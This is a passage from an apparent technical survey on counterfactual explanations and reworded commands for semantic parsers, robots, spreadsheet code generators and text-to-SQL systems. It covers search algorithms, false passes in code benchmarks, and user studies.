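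Zhong, Yu and Klein had inspected 100 queries that their test suite accepted and the clause comparison rejected, and found every one equivalent to its reference. The two findings are compatible, because the experts judged whether an answer fits the question, while Zhong, Yu and Klein compared queries with references. Where both experts agreed, their verdict matched the result from the single original database slightly more often (79.3% and 80.4%) than the result from the suite (76.7% and 73.6%). More tests do not help when the target is wrong, whether it is a reference query or a user's demonstration.

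False passes are also common in general-purpose code. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, a model has to change an existing project's code to resolve a reported issue, and the project's own tests check the change. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, added stricter tests, some of them written to catch plausible wrong solutions they had generated. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 changes that had passed (19.78%), and the leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one task, the code gives a password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 changes that did not convert other passwords to text. Those changes failed the new test, which used a password that was not text.

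It can be hard to tell whether a difference is an error. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an audit of 877 passing changes to the same benchmark's projects. Of these, 68 failed when the auditors ran all the developers' tests, and 260 behaved differently from the reference solution on generated tests. The auditors inspected 77 of the suspicious ones and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the code should do in the case that revealed the difference.

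### Why a search makes false passes more likely

Most of these figures concern one program per question. A search for an explanation tries many utterances and keeps one that passes, so it is more likely to find a wrong program that passes by coincidence. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 leads to a correct program, and 1% of the wrong programs happen to give the right answer. Among 1,000 candidates, the search will find about ten false passes for every true one. The true one may be the closest to the user's words, but as the "slowest" example shows, it may not be.

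An experiment on code generation is consistent with this. In *AdverMCTS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small language model searched for solutions to programming problems, guided by at most five public tests. On one benchmark, 43.44% of the final solutions were correct, compared with 55.33% when the full hidden test suite guided the same search. Part of the gain may come from better guidance during the search, and 55.33% is a best case because the same hidden tests were also used to judge the final solutions. Still, the result shows that a search with weak tests can return wrong programs when correct ones are within its reach.

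Rewriting prompts for a code model carries the same risk, and some students' prompts include the expected test answers. For the robot, Tolkachev and colleagues accept any program that fits the user's demonstration, and some of these programs may be spurious.

### Remedies and their costs

More results from the user rule out more spurious programs, especially if the system chooses the inputs well. Pasupat and Liang picked five of their 30 fictitious tables for each question so as to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the correct class. If the answers on the chosen tables divide the classes Q into groups F₁, F₂ and so on, and every class is equally likely at the start, the expected remaining uncertainty in bits is

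(1/|Q|) × Σ |Fₜ| log₂ |Fₜ|

With eight classes, the uncertainty is three bits at first. A table that splits them four and four reduces it to two bits, while one that splits them seven and one reduces it to about 2.5.

With perfect answers for the five tables, this procedure removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. With crowd workers' answers, it removed 92.1% in the cases where it worked, but it eliminated every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct class for 9%. Allowing one disagreement per program reduced the share of questions that lost every program from 11.3% to 3%, but the procedure then removed only 78% of the spurious programs. The same trade-off applies to an explanation system, since one mistaken answer can make the goal constraint impossible to satisfy.

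Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, made the questions easier to answer. Their system takes up to 16 candidate programs from a code model, builds a tiny database on which the most likely ones give different results, and has a person pick the right result from a list. In one example, the task is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A faulty query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. If Alice Jones has a dog and Alice Smith has a cat, it returns "Alice", and anyone looking at the small table can see that this is wrong.

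After each answer, the system multiplies each program's prior probability by the probability that a person would give that answer if the program were right, so one unfavourable answer makes a program less likely but doesn't rule it out. If two programs start at 0.6 and 0.4, and people pick the right one of two results 90% of the time, an answer in favour of the second raises its probability to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or about 0.86.

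Eleven people without programming experience used the system on 240 questions, with up to three database questions for each one. Their combined answers led to the right program 75% of the time. The benchmark's original expert annotations were right equally often, while the code model's first choice was right 59% of the time. The method fails if the right program is not among the candidates. An explanation system could apply this method to the programs behind its best few rewordings and question the user only when those programs differ. For the robot, it could show a second map with balls of two colours, on which "go to the ball" and "go to the blue ball" may lead to different places.

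Automatically generated tests spare the user this work but introduce errors. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, a language model wrote test inputs and decided which result was right. The tests caught 165 of the 291 wrong programs that had passed the public tests, but they also flagged 16.1% of the correct programs. On one benchmark, about 80% of the tests had a valid expected result. In *The Stochastic Shift* (2026), a language model invented counterexamples to SQL queries, and the method rejected around 32% of the correct queries.

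The system can also describe in words what the program behind a rewording does, much as the spreadsheet add-in turns generated code back into editable steps. The user would read "takes the 1st place with the largest time" beside the suggested rewording and could notice the mistake without supplying another result. The description has to be based on the program, because one based on the utterance would repeat the user's intention and hide the error. It also has to be precise enough to distinguish a faulty program from a correct one. "First names of students who have a cat and a dog" fits both the faulty query about Alice and the correct one, and Zhong, Snell and colleagues point out that even experts find it hard to tell the two apart by reading the code.

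## How can a search guarantee that a reworded command reaches the goal?

Tolkachev and colleagues run the parser on one candidate sentence after another and keep only the candidates that work. They call the result guaranteed because any sentence the search returns has already passed this check. The hard parts are keeping the list of candidates short enough and deciding what counts as working.

### The algorithm

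With s₀ for the user's utterance and y₀ for the result the user wanted, the general definition of a counterfactual explanation becomes

s* = arg min d(s, s₀) over all s in Lₖ(C), subject to ⟦f(s)⟧ = y₀

Here Lₖ(C) contains the sentences of the grammar C whose parse trees have a depth of at most k, d is the embedding distance, and "arg min" picks out the sentence s* for which d is smallest. The search is a single loop:

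1. Take the next sentence s from Lₖ(C).
2. Run the parser on it to get the program f(s).
3. Run the program, and discard the sentence if the result is not y₀.
4. Otherwise, compute the similarity of s to s₀, and keep s if it beats the best sentence so far.

The search guarantees that any sentence it returns will work, but it may not return one. The loop starts with no best sentence, so it returns nothing if every candidate fails. For example, if the user leads the robot into an empty corner, no program fits, so there is no explanation.

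The user's own words matter only in step 4, because the search picks from ready-made sentences instead of editing the original. Preintner and colleagues swapped words in the user's description, and GPT-4o-mini judged only 14% to 39% of the results grammatical, depending on the model and on how they chose the new words. They also note that their embedding similarity penalises an unrelated word too little if the key words stay in place. A search over grammar sentences avoids both problems because no candidate contains an unrelated word or a broken phrase.

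Limiting the search to the grammar also makes it miss some good sentences. The parser may well interpret "walk to the blue ball" correctly, but if the grammar lacks the word "walk", the search can't suggest that sentence, even to a user who typed "walk to the blue circle".

### The robot and its parser

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues built BabyAI, a grid of rooms joined by doors, some of them locked. Tolkachev and colleagues adapted it so that a person can tell a robot to go to, pick up or put down an object, and can combine several commands. In one of their harder tasks, the robot has to pick up a green key and then put a yellow box beside a grey ball.

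Because each sentence in the grammar has its own program, Tolkachev and colleagues could generate the 1,000 training pairs without human labels. Their parser, TranX, builds a program piece by piece, as neural parsers typically do. The rules of the formal language determine which pieces are available at each step (Yin and Neubig, 2018, *TRANX*). After choosing the action "go to", for example, the parser has to fill a slot for an object and can't put a second action there.

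Every output is therefore a well-formed program, but not always the right one. On a standard set of questions about US geography, TranX was right about 88% of the time. It should do better on sentences from the same small grammar as its training data, but the check is still needed.

Tolkachev and colleagues assume that the training data includes every sentence in the search space, so that the parser handles them all correctly. With 1,000 examples, this can be true only if the search space has at most 1,000 sentences. In a larger space, the parser must handle new combinations of familiar words and may get some wrong. The guarantee still holds, because it depends on the check in step 3 rather than on this assumption. But a badly trained parser would make the explanations worse, since fewer natural sentences would pass the check.

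A grammar alone cannot guarantee that a command reaches the goal. In *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (2026), a language model converts a request into a structured command, and a grammar parser checks whether the command is well formed. If it is not, the model receives the error message and tries again. The robot then receives a valid command, but it can still go to the wrong object.

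### From one path to a set of programs

Step 3 compares the program's result with the user's demonstration, which is too strict a test for a robot. Suppose the robot has to reach a square three columns to the right and two rows down. Ten equally short routes lead there, and the user demonstrates only one. If the program for "Go to the blue ball" takes another, the comparison rejects the right program. Commands also leave details open. "Go to a red door" allows any red door, and a command to fetch something from a locked room leaves out the key the robot must find first.

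Tolkachev and colleagues therefore replace the single result with a set of programs. Given the demonstration y₀, they list all programs, up to a depth limit, that are consistent with it. With Π(y₀) for this set, the goal constraint becomes

f(s) ∈ Π(y₀)

BabyAI includes a verifier that checks whether a sequence of actions fulfills a given instruction.

Tolkachev and colleagues chose the depth limit to make the set large while keeping their experiments fast. A limit that is too low can distort the explanation. In the task with the green key, a limit of one command would exclude the full program. The demonstration ends with the yellow box next to the grey ball, so the command for that half of the task would still be consistent with the demonstration, and the user could receive it as the explanation for the whole task.

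The new constraint is also weaker than the old one because it requires the program to permit the demonstrated path, but does not require every path the program permits to satisfy the user. Suppose a room contains a blue ball and a red ball, and the user leads the robot to the blue one. "Go to a ball" is consistent because it permits this path, but a robot given this command may go to the red ball. To prevent this, a system could run the program and check where the robot ends up, or accept a description only if no other object on the map fits it.

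### A search through a toy grammar

The language of 360 commands from the earlier calculation is small enough that we can follow the search in detail. It has six colours and three kinds of object (balls, boxes and keys), which makes 18 descriptions such as "the blue ball". These give 18 "go to" commands, 18 "pick up" commands and 18 × 18 = 324 commands to put one object next to another. The word "then" joins commands into sequences.

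| Commands in the sequence | Sentences of this length | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 129,600 | 129,960 |
| 3 | 46,656,000 | 46,785,960 |

If the parser handles 1,000 sentences per second, the search takes about a third of a second for single commands, two minutes for sequences of up to two, and 13 hours for sequences of up to three.

Suppose a user types "Go to the blue circle" and the command fails. The user then demonstrates a path where the robot passes next to a grey key, but no other object, and stops next to the blue ball without moving anything on the way. A program is consistent with this path if the path completes the program's commands in order and completes the last one at the final step. With at most two commands, three programs are consistent: "go to the blue ball", "go to the grey key, then go to the blue ball", and the redundant "go to the blue ball,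 then go to the blue ball".

The table shows some of the candidates in the order in which the loop might reach them, with invented similarity scores.

| Candidate | Similarity to "Go to the blue circle" | Consistent with the path? | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 0.91 | No | None |
| Go to the blue ball | 0.96 | Yes | Go to the blue ball |
| Go to the blue box | 0.97 | No | Go to the blue ball |
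| Pick up the blue ball | 0.88 | No | Go to the blue ball |
| Go to the grey key, then go to the blue ball | 0.85 | Yes | Go to the blue ball |
| Go to the blue ball, then go to the blue ball | 0.90 | Yes | Go to the blue ball |

The search returns "Go to the blue ball". Without the goal constraint, it would have returned "Go to the blue box", which has the highest similarity.

### Cheaper orders of search

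The loop runs the parser on all 129,960 sentences but needs only three similarity scores, one for each success. A search can instead compute the similarity of every sentence first, then run the parser on them from most to least similar and stop at the first success. In the example, it tries "Go to the blue box", then "Go to the blue ball", and stops after two parser runs. The result is always as close to the user's words as the full loop's, because no untested sentence has a higher similarity. The two searches can return different sentences only when successful sentences tie for the highest similarity.

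The grammar's sentences do not depend on the user, so the system can embed them all in advance. Each new request then requires only one more embedding and a comparison with the stored vectors. With DistilBERT's 768-entry vectors, at four bytes per entry, the vectors for 129,960 sentences take about 400 megabytes, but those for sequences of up to three commands would take about 144 gigabytes.

This order saves few parser runs when the nearest success is far down the list, and none when no sentence succeeds. For the path into an empty corner, the search would have to run the parser on every sentence before reporting that no explanation exists.

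### Starting from the consistent programs

A third option is to find the consistent programs first and write out the sentence for each. In the example, this gives three sentences. The system computes the similarity of each and runs the parser on the most similar one, which passes.

Writing sentences from programs is an established technique in semantic parsing. *From Paraphrasing to Semantic Parsing* (2021) uses a grammar whose rules produce a sentence and its program together, so that each determines the other. *Improving Semantic Parsing with Neural Generator-Reranker Architecture* (2019) uses templates to turn a parser's candidate programs into sentences, such as "player that has the largest number of rebounds", and ranks them by how well they paraphrase the user's question. Those candidates are the parser's predictions of what the user meant. A search for explanations takes its candidates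 from the demonstration instead, so they can include the right program even when all the parser's predictions are wrong.

The search can find the consistent programs without testing all 129,960 programs against the path. A sequence is consistent only if the path completes each of its commands, so it is enough to test the 360 single commands, note when the path completes each one, and combine them in order. Here the path completes only two commands, "go to the grey key" on the way and "go to the blue ball" at the end. Allowing a third command in a sequence adds three consistent programs and requires no further tests, although the number of sentences rises to 46.8 million.

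Systems that write programs from examples use the same idea on a larger scale. They store the programs in a graph called a version space algebra, where some nodes represent a choice between sets of programs and others represent every combination of certain parts. According to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017), such graphs handle sets of up to 10⁵⁰ programs. *SynGuar* (2021) counts the programs by adding at the first kind of node and multiplying at the second. The example has one single-command program, and its two-command programs have two options for the first command and one for the second, so the count is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. However, 10⁵⁰ sentences are too many to write out, and the graph doesn't directly show which is closest to the user's words, because a sentence's cosine similarity is not a sum of scores for its parts.

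For sequences of up to two commands, the three orders require the following work in the example:

| Order | Similarities computed | Parser runs | Programs tested against the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sentence in turn | 3 | 129,960 | 129,960 |
| Most similar sentence first | 129,960 | 2 | 2 |
| Consistent programs first | 3 | 1 | 360 |

Starting from the programs gives the same answer as the full loop if the parser reads every sentence in the search space correctly and the limits on programs and sentences match. If the parser makes mistakes, the answers can differ. Suppose it reads "Go to the blue box" as a command to go to the blue ball. The full loop then returns this sentence because it leads to a consistent program and has the highest similarity. The search that starts from the programs never considers the sentence because the grammar pairs it with a different program.

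The full loop gives the right answer under the formal definition, since "Go to the blue box" is the closest wording that works. But users would learn a false meaning of "box" from it, and it will stop working once somebody fixes the parser. The answer from the consistent programs is better for teaching users, while a developer looking for faults in the parser would learn more from the full loop's answer.

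The search that starts from the programs must still run the parser on the chosen sentence at the end, because the parser may misread it. If the parser misreads the sentences for all the consistent programs, this search may find nothing even though the full loop would have found a wording that works.

A system can search quickly and still use the exact definition if it runs the parser once on every sentence in the search space and stores, for each program, all the sentences that produce it. It can then look up the consistent programs and get every qualifying sentence, including those the parser misreads. The table is valid only for that version of the parser.

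Tolkachev and colleagues describe the full loop and mention only in passing that the structure of the constraint might help to prune the search. Since the robot moves no objects in the demonstration, the system could drop every sentence that contains "pick up" or "put", which leaves 18 + 18² = 342 of the 129,960 candidates. Like the search from the programs, this pruning can lose a sentence that works only because the parser misreads it.

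### What the guarantee covers

The search shows that the parser turns one exact sentence into a particular program, and that this program is consistent with one demonstration on one map.

As long as the parser is deterministic and nobody retrains it, "Go to the blue ball" will produce the same program tomorrow and on other maps, because the parser's only input is the utterance. If a model chooses its output partly at random, one successful check doesn't guarantee that the sentence will work again. A sentence that works 70% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single check, and it may fail on the user's next attempt.

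The link from program to goal is less certain, because the search has checked it on only one map. "Go to the grey key, then go to the blue ball" fits the demonstrated path, but it is a spurious program if the user only wanted the ball. On a map where the key is in a distant room, it sends the robot on a long detour. The similarity score makes the search less likely to choose this program but does not rule it out.

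The guarantee does not cover variations of the sentence. A user who reads "Go to the blue ball" may later type "Head over to the blue ball", which is outside the grammar, and a parser trained only on sentences from the grammar may misinterpret it. Nor does the guarantee cover "Go to the red ball", which the search may have discarded without establishing whether the parser interpreted it correctly. The parser probably did, and people will naturally generalise from one example to the other. Tolkachev and colleagues ran a user study on whether people generalise successfully.

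### From one sentence to a rule

A rule such as "say 'ball', whatever the colour" would cover many sentences. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute such rules for classifiers whose inputs are lists of features.

In their example, a model answers 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 0, and an ordinary counterfactual would be (1, 1, 0). The corresponding rule is "change x₂ to 1 and keep x₁ at 1", which makes the answer 1 whatever x₃ is. The features that must keep their values, here x₁, form the rule's support. A second rule, "change x₃ to 1", needs no support, because the answer is then 1 for any x₁ and x₂.

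Their algorithm relies on a solver that can answer questions about all possible inputs, and it makes two passes:

1. It starts with every feature free to change and tries to fix each one in turn at its original value. A feature stays fixed if some input with a different answer still remains. The features it cannot fix are the ones to change, and the solver supplies an input that changes only those.
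2. It starts from that input and tries to free each unchanged feature in turn. A feature stays free if the answer is the same for all its values. The features it cannot free form the support.

For the input (1, 0, 0), the first pass can fix x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. The second pass frees both x₁ and x₂, which gives the rule "change x₃ to 1". If the first pass goes through the features in reverse, the search gives the rule about x₂ instead. With m features, the two passes call the solver fewer than 2m times.

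Ignatiev and colleagues computed such rules for 3,755 predictions from 21 data sets. Each rule took an average of 2.1 seconds for models made of decision trees and 0.3 seconds for small neural networks, and changed about two features on average. Their coverage varied a lot. With the tree models, an average of 58% of the features were free, or 49% counting only features the model used. With the neural networks, only 17% were free, and 22% of the rules covered only a single input. Choosing a better starting point for the second pass raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of single-input rules to 12%.

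Amgoud and Cooper prove that, for some inputs of some models, no change rules out the old outcome for every input that includes it. Nearly all existing methods guarantee only an ordinary counterfactual, which is a change that alters the outcome for the original input. In their example, a model recommends a mountain trip on a mild day to a friend who likes climbing. If the friend liked skiing instead, the model would recommend the cinema, but on a freezing day it sends skiers to the mountains. Adding a condition such as "if the day stays mild", called a support, limits the rule to inputs where the change works. A rule with a support exists whenever an ordinary counterfactual does, but in the worst case the support includes every unchanged feature and the rule covers only one input.

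This worst case is normal for a parser when the target is an exact program. Each program in the toy language has only one sentence, so if the parser reads every sentence correctly, no word can change without missing the target. A rule can be broader only if it concerns part of the program, such as the rule that the word "ball" always leads to a ball in the program.

Such a rule would be hard to prove with a solver when the model is a neural parser. The networks that Ignatiev and colleagues examined had at most 1,121 adjustable parameters and 60 input features, while a neural parser is far larger and takes sentences of varying length. If the grammar is small, the system can instead run the parser on every sentence the rule covers. The word "ball" occurs in 192 of the 360 single commands, so 192 parser runs would be enough to prove or disprove the rule for single commands. Exhaustive checking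 cannot show that "circle" always fails, because the sentences that contain it lie outside the grammar and cannot be listed in full.

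## Do reworded commands help the people who see them?

A suggested command can pass every check and still not help the person who reads it. Tolkachev and colleagues therefore ran two studies with people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one, participants judged how well the suggestions from the grammar search matched what somebody had meant. In the other, they wrote commands for the robot and saw a suggestion after each one.

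### Two studies with the simulated robot

The researchers picked 17 tasks of varying difficulty, from "go to the green ball" to the task with the green key and the yellow box. People watched a video of the robot completing each task and wrote one command for it, which produced 127 commands per task. For every command, the researchers generated three suggestions:

- The full method chose the sentence closest to the user's words among those consistent with the path in the video.
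- A version without the goal constraint chose the closest sentence in the grammar, whatever it would make the robot do.
- A version without the user's words chose, among the sentences consistent with the path, the one with the most natural wording according to the language model GPT-2.

Fifty participants then saw one randomly chosen command for each task, along with the video and the three suggestions, and picked the suggestion closest in meaning to the command.

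In the second study, which also had 50 responses, people wrote a command for each task and immediately saw a suggestion for it. Tolkachev and colleagues counted how often the parser turned people's own commands into a program consistent with the task, using only the last 10 tasks to give people time to learn. Each command was for a new task, so copying the previous suggestion would rarely have worked.

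| Suggestions | Chosen as closest in meaning | Later commands parsed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 41.4% ± 1.48 | 50.8% ± 2.22 |
| Without the goal constraint | 34.0% ± 1.42 | 49.2% ± 2.01 |
| Without the user's words | 24.6% ± 1.29 | 46.2% ± 1.96 |
| None | – | 10.2% ± 0.74 |

The full method has a modest but probably real lead on closeness of meaning. Choosing at random among the three suggestions would give each one 33.3%. If the 850 choices (50 people on 17 tasks) were independent, the 7.4-point gap between the first two rows would have a standard error of about 3 points. Participants had to pick a suggestion even if all three missed the meaning, so the figures rank the suggestions against each other but do not measure how many were right.

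The version without the goal constraint always suggests the sentence that the embedding scores as most similar. People often preferred another sentence, so the demonstration seems to supply some of the meaning that the embedding misses. The video may have exaggerated this effect by drawing people toward sentences that described what they had just seen. But matching the video was clearly not enough, since the suggestions that ignored the user's words also matched it and came last.

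In the second study, by contrast, suggestions of any kind raised the success rate from about one in ten to about one in two. Even the version that ignored the user's words gained 36.0 points, compared with 40.6 for the full method. The goal constraint added only 1.6 points, which is less than the reported margin. Tolkachev and colleagues do not define that margin, but it is about the size of one standard error for 500 commands (50 people with 10 tasks each), so a 95% interval would be roughly twice as wide. With groups of that size, 1.6 points is eight commands.

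Tolkachev and colleagues conclude that fitting the suggestion to the user's words improves performance further, but the evidence for this is also weak. The gap between the first and third rows is 4.6 points, about one and a half standard errors, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person contributed ten commands.

### What people may have learned

The large gain most likely came from people learning the robot's vocabulary and sentence patterns. The parser had been trained only on sentences from the grammar, so it failed on most commands people phrased in their own words. People can imitate the right style after reading several sentences in it, even if some of those sentences describe the wrong goal. For example, someone who types "Could you head over to the blue circle?" and reads "Go to the blue box" learns to use a short command with a verb, a colour and an object, though not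 to call the circle a "ball".

If so, the examples don't need to be counterfactual explanations. The study had no group that read a fixed list of sample commands before starting, which would have shown whether the search was necessary. It compared three ways of choosing a sentence against giving people no help. It is unclear from the paper whether the people who got no help were a new group or the ones who wrote the commands for the first study.

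The goal constraint requires extra effort from the user. In the study, the video supplied the demonstration, but a real user would have to steer the robot to the ball, and by then the job might already be done. A gain of 1.6 points is small for that much work if the aim is only to teach the command language, but the constraint is essential if the present command has to succeed. The study did not measure how much the constraint helps commands succeed, because nobody resubmitted a failed command with the suggested wording.

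Even with the suggestions, about half of the later commands failed. Some of the successes may be spurious, because "go to a ball" counts as correct if the robot in the video went to a ball. People kept receiving suggestions until the end, so the results don't show whether they would remember the wording a week later.

### Turning code back into a request

Liu and colleagues tried to teach people the right wording without asking for a demonstration. Their spreadsheet add-in shows users how to request what the system has just done. They call this grounded abstraction matching. Abstraction matching is the problem of finding the words and level of detail that a system can act on, and it is grounded here because the suggested wording comes from code generated for the user's own request.

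An ordinary program, not a language model, produces the wording in three steps:

1. It works out the type of every part of the generated Python code. This is necessary because the same notation can have different meanings. Square brackets after a table select a column, but square brackets after a piece of text select a character.
2. It translates the code into a simpler form without the details that only matter to Python, such as the ".str" that has to precede any operation on a column of text.
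3. It fills in a template for each operation. A chain of operations becomes a list of steps, such as selecting the column "Missions" and then counting "STS". An operation that combines two results, such as a division, becomes a single phrase.

A reworded command has to make sense to a person and also work as a command, and these aims sometimes conflict. "String" is a precise term for the code model but means little to most spreadsheet users, so Liu and colleagues chose "text" after checking that the model understood it. Python also counts positions from zero, so the add-in adds one to each position before displaying it and subtracts one before sending the request back to the model.

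The 85% success rate of this wording comes from feeding it back into the code model and comparing the results of the old and new code. The rate was about the same for 126 requests based on questions from an online forum and for 191 requests from the user study.

### The study with 24 spreadsheet users

Liu and colleagues gave 12 people this add-in and another 12 a version with general advice. The advice was to break the task into steps, state what kind of result they expected, and avoid terms that need background knowledge. Both groups worked on three tasks: counting the Super Bowls won by New Orleans, calculating the average mission length of each astronaut, and finding houses that met three criteria.

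All 24 people solved all three tasks. On average, the group with grounded wording took longer (32 minutes 38 seconds, against 27 minutes 51 seconds) and made more attempts, such as 4.5 rather than 2.4 on the houses task. These differences were not statistically significant, nor were those in people's ratings of their mental effort and the add-in's usability. With 12 people per group, the study was likely to detect only a large effect. Both groups had help, so the study doesn't show how either version compares with no help.

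The groups did differ in how they revised failed requests. People who saw grounded wording moved on to the next step of a task 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group, and used code-like notation less often (23 times, compared with 39). Liu and colleagues use the houses to explain the first difference. The code often checked only one or two of the three criteria. People who saw grounded wording could tell from the displayed steps which one was missing and build on the partial answer, while the other group was more likely to discard it.

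Seven of the 12 people picked up words and phrases from the displayed steps, and several said in interviews that they trusted the system more. One participant described learning "what it wants me to say". Liu and colleagues conclude that the add-in improves people's understanding of what the model can do. Their evidence comes from interviews and from behaviour while the help was on the screen. Nobody had to write requests without it afterwards.

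### Restating a result and correcting it

In one task, the code model was asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but it counted the games played there. The add-in displayed "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and a participant saw at once that the column should have been "Winner". The add-in had described the mistake accurately but, unlike a counterfactual explanation, it left the user to find the correction.

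With s₀ for the original request, a restatement r and a counterfactual explanation s* have to meet different conditions:

⟦f(r)⟧ = ⟦f(s₀)⟧

⟦f(s*)⟧ = y₀, where y₀ ≠ ⟦f(s₀)⟧

For somebody who doesn't know how to fix a request, a counterfactual explanation is more useful than restating, but it requires the user to know the right result, y₀. A person who asks how many games New Orleans won usually doesn't know the answer. Restating therefore suits questions, while counterfactual explanations suit tasks where the user can show or recognise the right result, such as a robot's path or a few cells of a new column.

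Both studies are now mostly of historical interest because their models are old. A current language model would very probably guess that "circle" means the ball. Liu and colleagues expected the underlying problem to persist as models improved, because people would use better models for more complex and riskier tasks. Newer studies give some support to this view, although none shows people a counterfactual explanation in the strict sense.

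### Coding assistants

Developers seldom reword a failed request on their own. Nam, Omran and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing*, analysed a month of logs from a tool at Google that edits selected code on request. After rejecting an edit, developers most often started typing in the code themselves (33.5% of cases), and in 24.3% they sent another request. About 7% of some 100,000 requests repeated the previous prompt word for word. When developers changed a prompt for the same task, the changes were usually small. The researchers also built a tool that improves prompts automatically, and they suggest, but did not test, that showing people the improved versions could teach them to write better ones.

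NaturalEdit (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025), an extension for a popular code editor, shows people a more precise version of what they asked for. The system first summarises the selected code in plain language. The developer types an instruction, and the system marks the changes it would make to the summary. It changes the code only after the developer has approved or corrected the new summary.

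Twenty developers used NaturalEdit for one programming task and a reduced version for another. In the reduced version, they could either edit a fixed summary by hand, much like the steps in the spreadsheet add-in, or give the system a direct instruction. Developers completed 95.0% of the work correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with the reduced version. Each task had three parts, so these figures correspond to 57 and 49 of 60 parts. The times were similar, at about 21 minutes with NaturalEdit and 19 with the reduced version.

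The reduced version lacked three features at once, including links between each phrase of the summary and the matching code, so the study can't show how much the rewording itself contributed. Judging from the logs, the rewording seems to have made requests more precise. The typical instruction had 12 words, and the resulting change to the summary had 18. For instance, one developer asked for the "best" value of a score, and the system changed this to "highest", which made clear that larger values were better. In another case, the new summary showed that the system was about to write out particular month names instead of following a general date format, so the developer could correct this before any code changed.

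The students in Lucchetti and colleagues' study also needed such information, because rewording a prompt without adding a new fact led to success less than half the time.

People were also much more willing to approve a rewording than to write one. With the reduced version, they made 95 of 111 changes by direct instruction rather than edit the summary by hand. With NaturalEdit, they made 72 of 104 changes through the summary. An earlier study of 15 developers, *Exploring Direct Instruction and Summary-Mediated Prompting in LLM-Assisted Code Modification* (2025), also found that editing summaries took too much effort for what it achieved.

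Rewording makes results worse when the original request is already clear. On two standard sets of editing problems, rewording through a summary lowered the share of correct solutions by about 2 percentage points on average. The share fell by about 4 points for detailed instructions and rose by half a point for short, vague ones. Most of the errors arose because the summary left out a detail, such as a boundary condition.

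### Questions to databases

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCS* that the best systems now answer more than 80% of the questions in the Spider 2.0 benchmark correctly. Those questions are long and mostly unambiguous. On a new set of deliberately ambiguous questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached only 51%, even though it could ask a simulated user questions. "How many GitHub issues are opened in 2025?", for example, is ambiguous because it may or may not include old issues reopened that year. The open model gpt-oss-120b was right 52% of the time when it received the intended interpretation, and 26% when it had to find out the interpretation itself.

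In such cases the obstacle is an ambiguity that the user may not have noticed, rather than an unknown word. Hu and colleagues propose showing the possible interpretations as multiple-choice questions, arguing that people find it easier to recognise the right meaning than to put it into words. *AmbiSQL* (2025) does this and then uses the answers to rewrite the question without the ambiguity. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, except that the user specifies the target by choosing a meaning instead of supplying a result.

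*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) generates many possible queries, groups those that do the same thing, and asks the question expected to rule out the most alternatives. In a study with 12 people, the system helped participants notice interpretations they had not thought of.

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, had 14 physicians query a database of patient records with two systems. One answered each question separately, and the other could ask for clarification and suggest follow-up questions. The physicians rated the conversational system's usability at 85.9 out of 100 and the other's at 68.2. These ratings cover the whole conversation, so they do not isolate the effect of better wording.

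The researchers also analysed conversations with the second system, including some from two pilot studies:

| Origin of the question | Share that needed clarification |
|---|---|
| Written freely by the user | 24.8% (40 of 161) |
| Prepared by the researchers | 1.8% (1 of 56) |
| Suggested by the system | 1.7% (1 of 60) |

Tests that use only prepared questions can miss most of the difficulty. In 64% of the cases, the missing information concerned medicine or the records, such as which patients to count or which of several measurements to use. One round of clarification resolved 36 of 42 cases.

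The system's own suggestions were almost always clear, but people accepted only 60 of 183 (32.8%). Most suggestions were simple variations, such as an extra condition, and did not reflect what the physician was trying to find out. A suggestion that the system can process is of little use if it addresses a different question. A goal constraint is meant to prevent this, but it needs information about the user's goal, and these suggestions were generated without it.

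### Robots that still depend on the exact word

In robotics, the old vocabulary problem persists even with large models. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) examined two models that turn camera images and a command directly into movements. In simulation, one succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered its success rate by 56 percentage points.

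The researchers' remedy is to reword commands before the robot acts. They tried thousands of phrasings on training tasks and had a language model condense the results into 10 to 20 rules, such as always writing "plate" instead of "dish". A language model then applies these rules to every new command.

For a realistic test, the researchers showed people aged 11 to 85 videos of 12 other tasks and asked how they would request each one, which produced 363 different phrasings. Rewording these raised the other robot model's success rate from 23% to between 28% and 29%, a relative gain of 20% to 25%. The detailed rules improved success by 6% to 11% in relative terms over a rewrite under a single generic rule, so part of the gain came from rewording of any kind.

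The people who wrote these commands never saw the reworded versions, so the study measures how much the rewordings help the robot, not what people could learn from them. Preintner and colleagues intended their rewordings to help people describe objects to a robot, but they ran no user study.

Silent rewording means users don't have to learn how the robot responds to different wordings, which would sometimes be hard to learn anyway. Adding "purple" to a command about an eggplant raised success by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another. A counterfactual explanation could correctly show that adding the colour helps on the first task, but a user who then added it on the second would make the robot less likely to succeed.

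## Can rewriting the prompt make a code model produce the right program?

A search can try all the robot's commands because a grammar defines them, but it cannot try every rewording of a code model's prompt, which can be any text. Instead, a language model proposes rewordings, the code model writes a program for each one, and tests check whether the program is right. This method can find a rewording that works, but it cannot show that no other working rewording is closer to the original prompt.

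### How DualFix rewrites a problem

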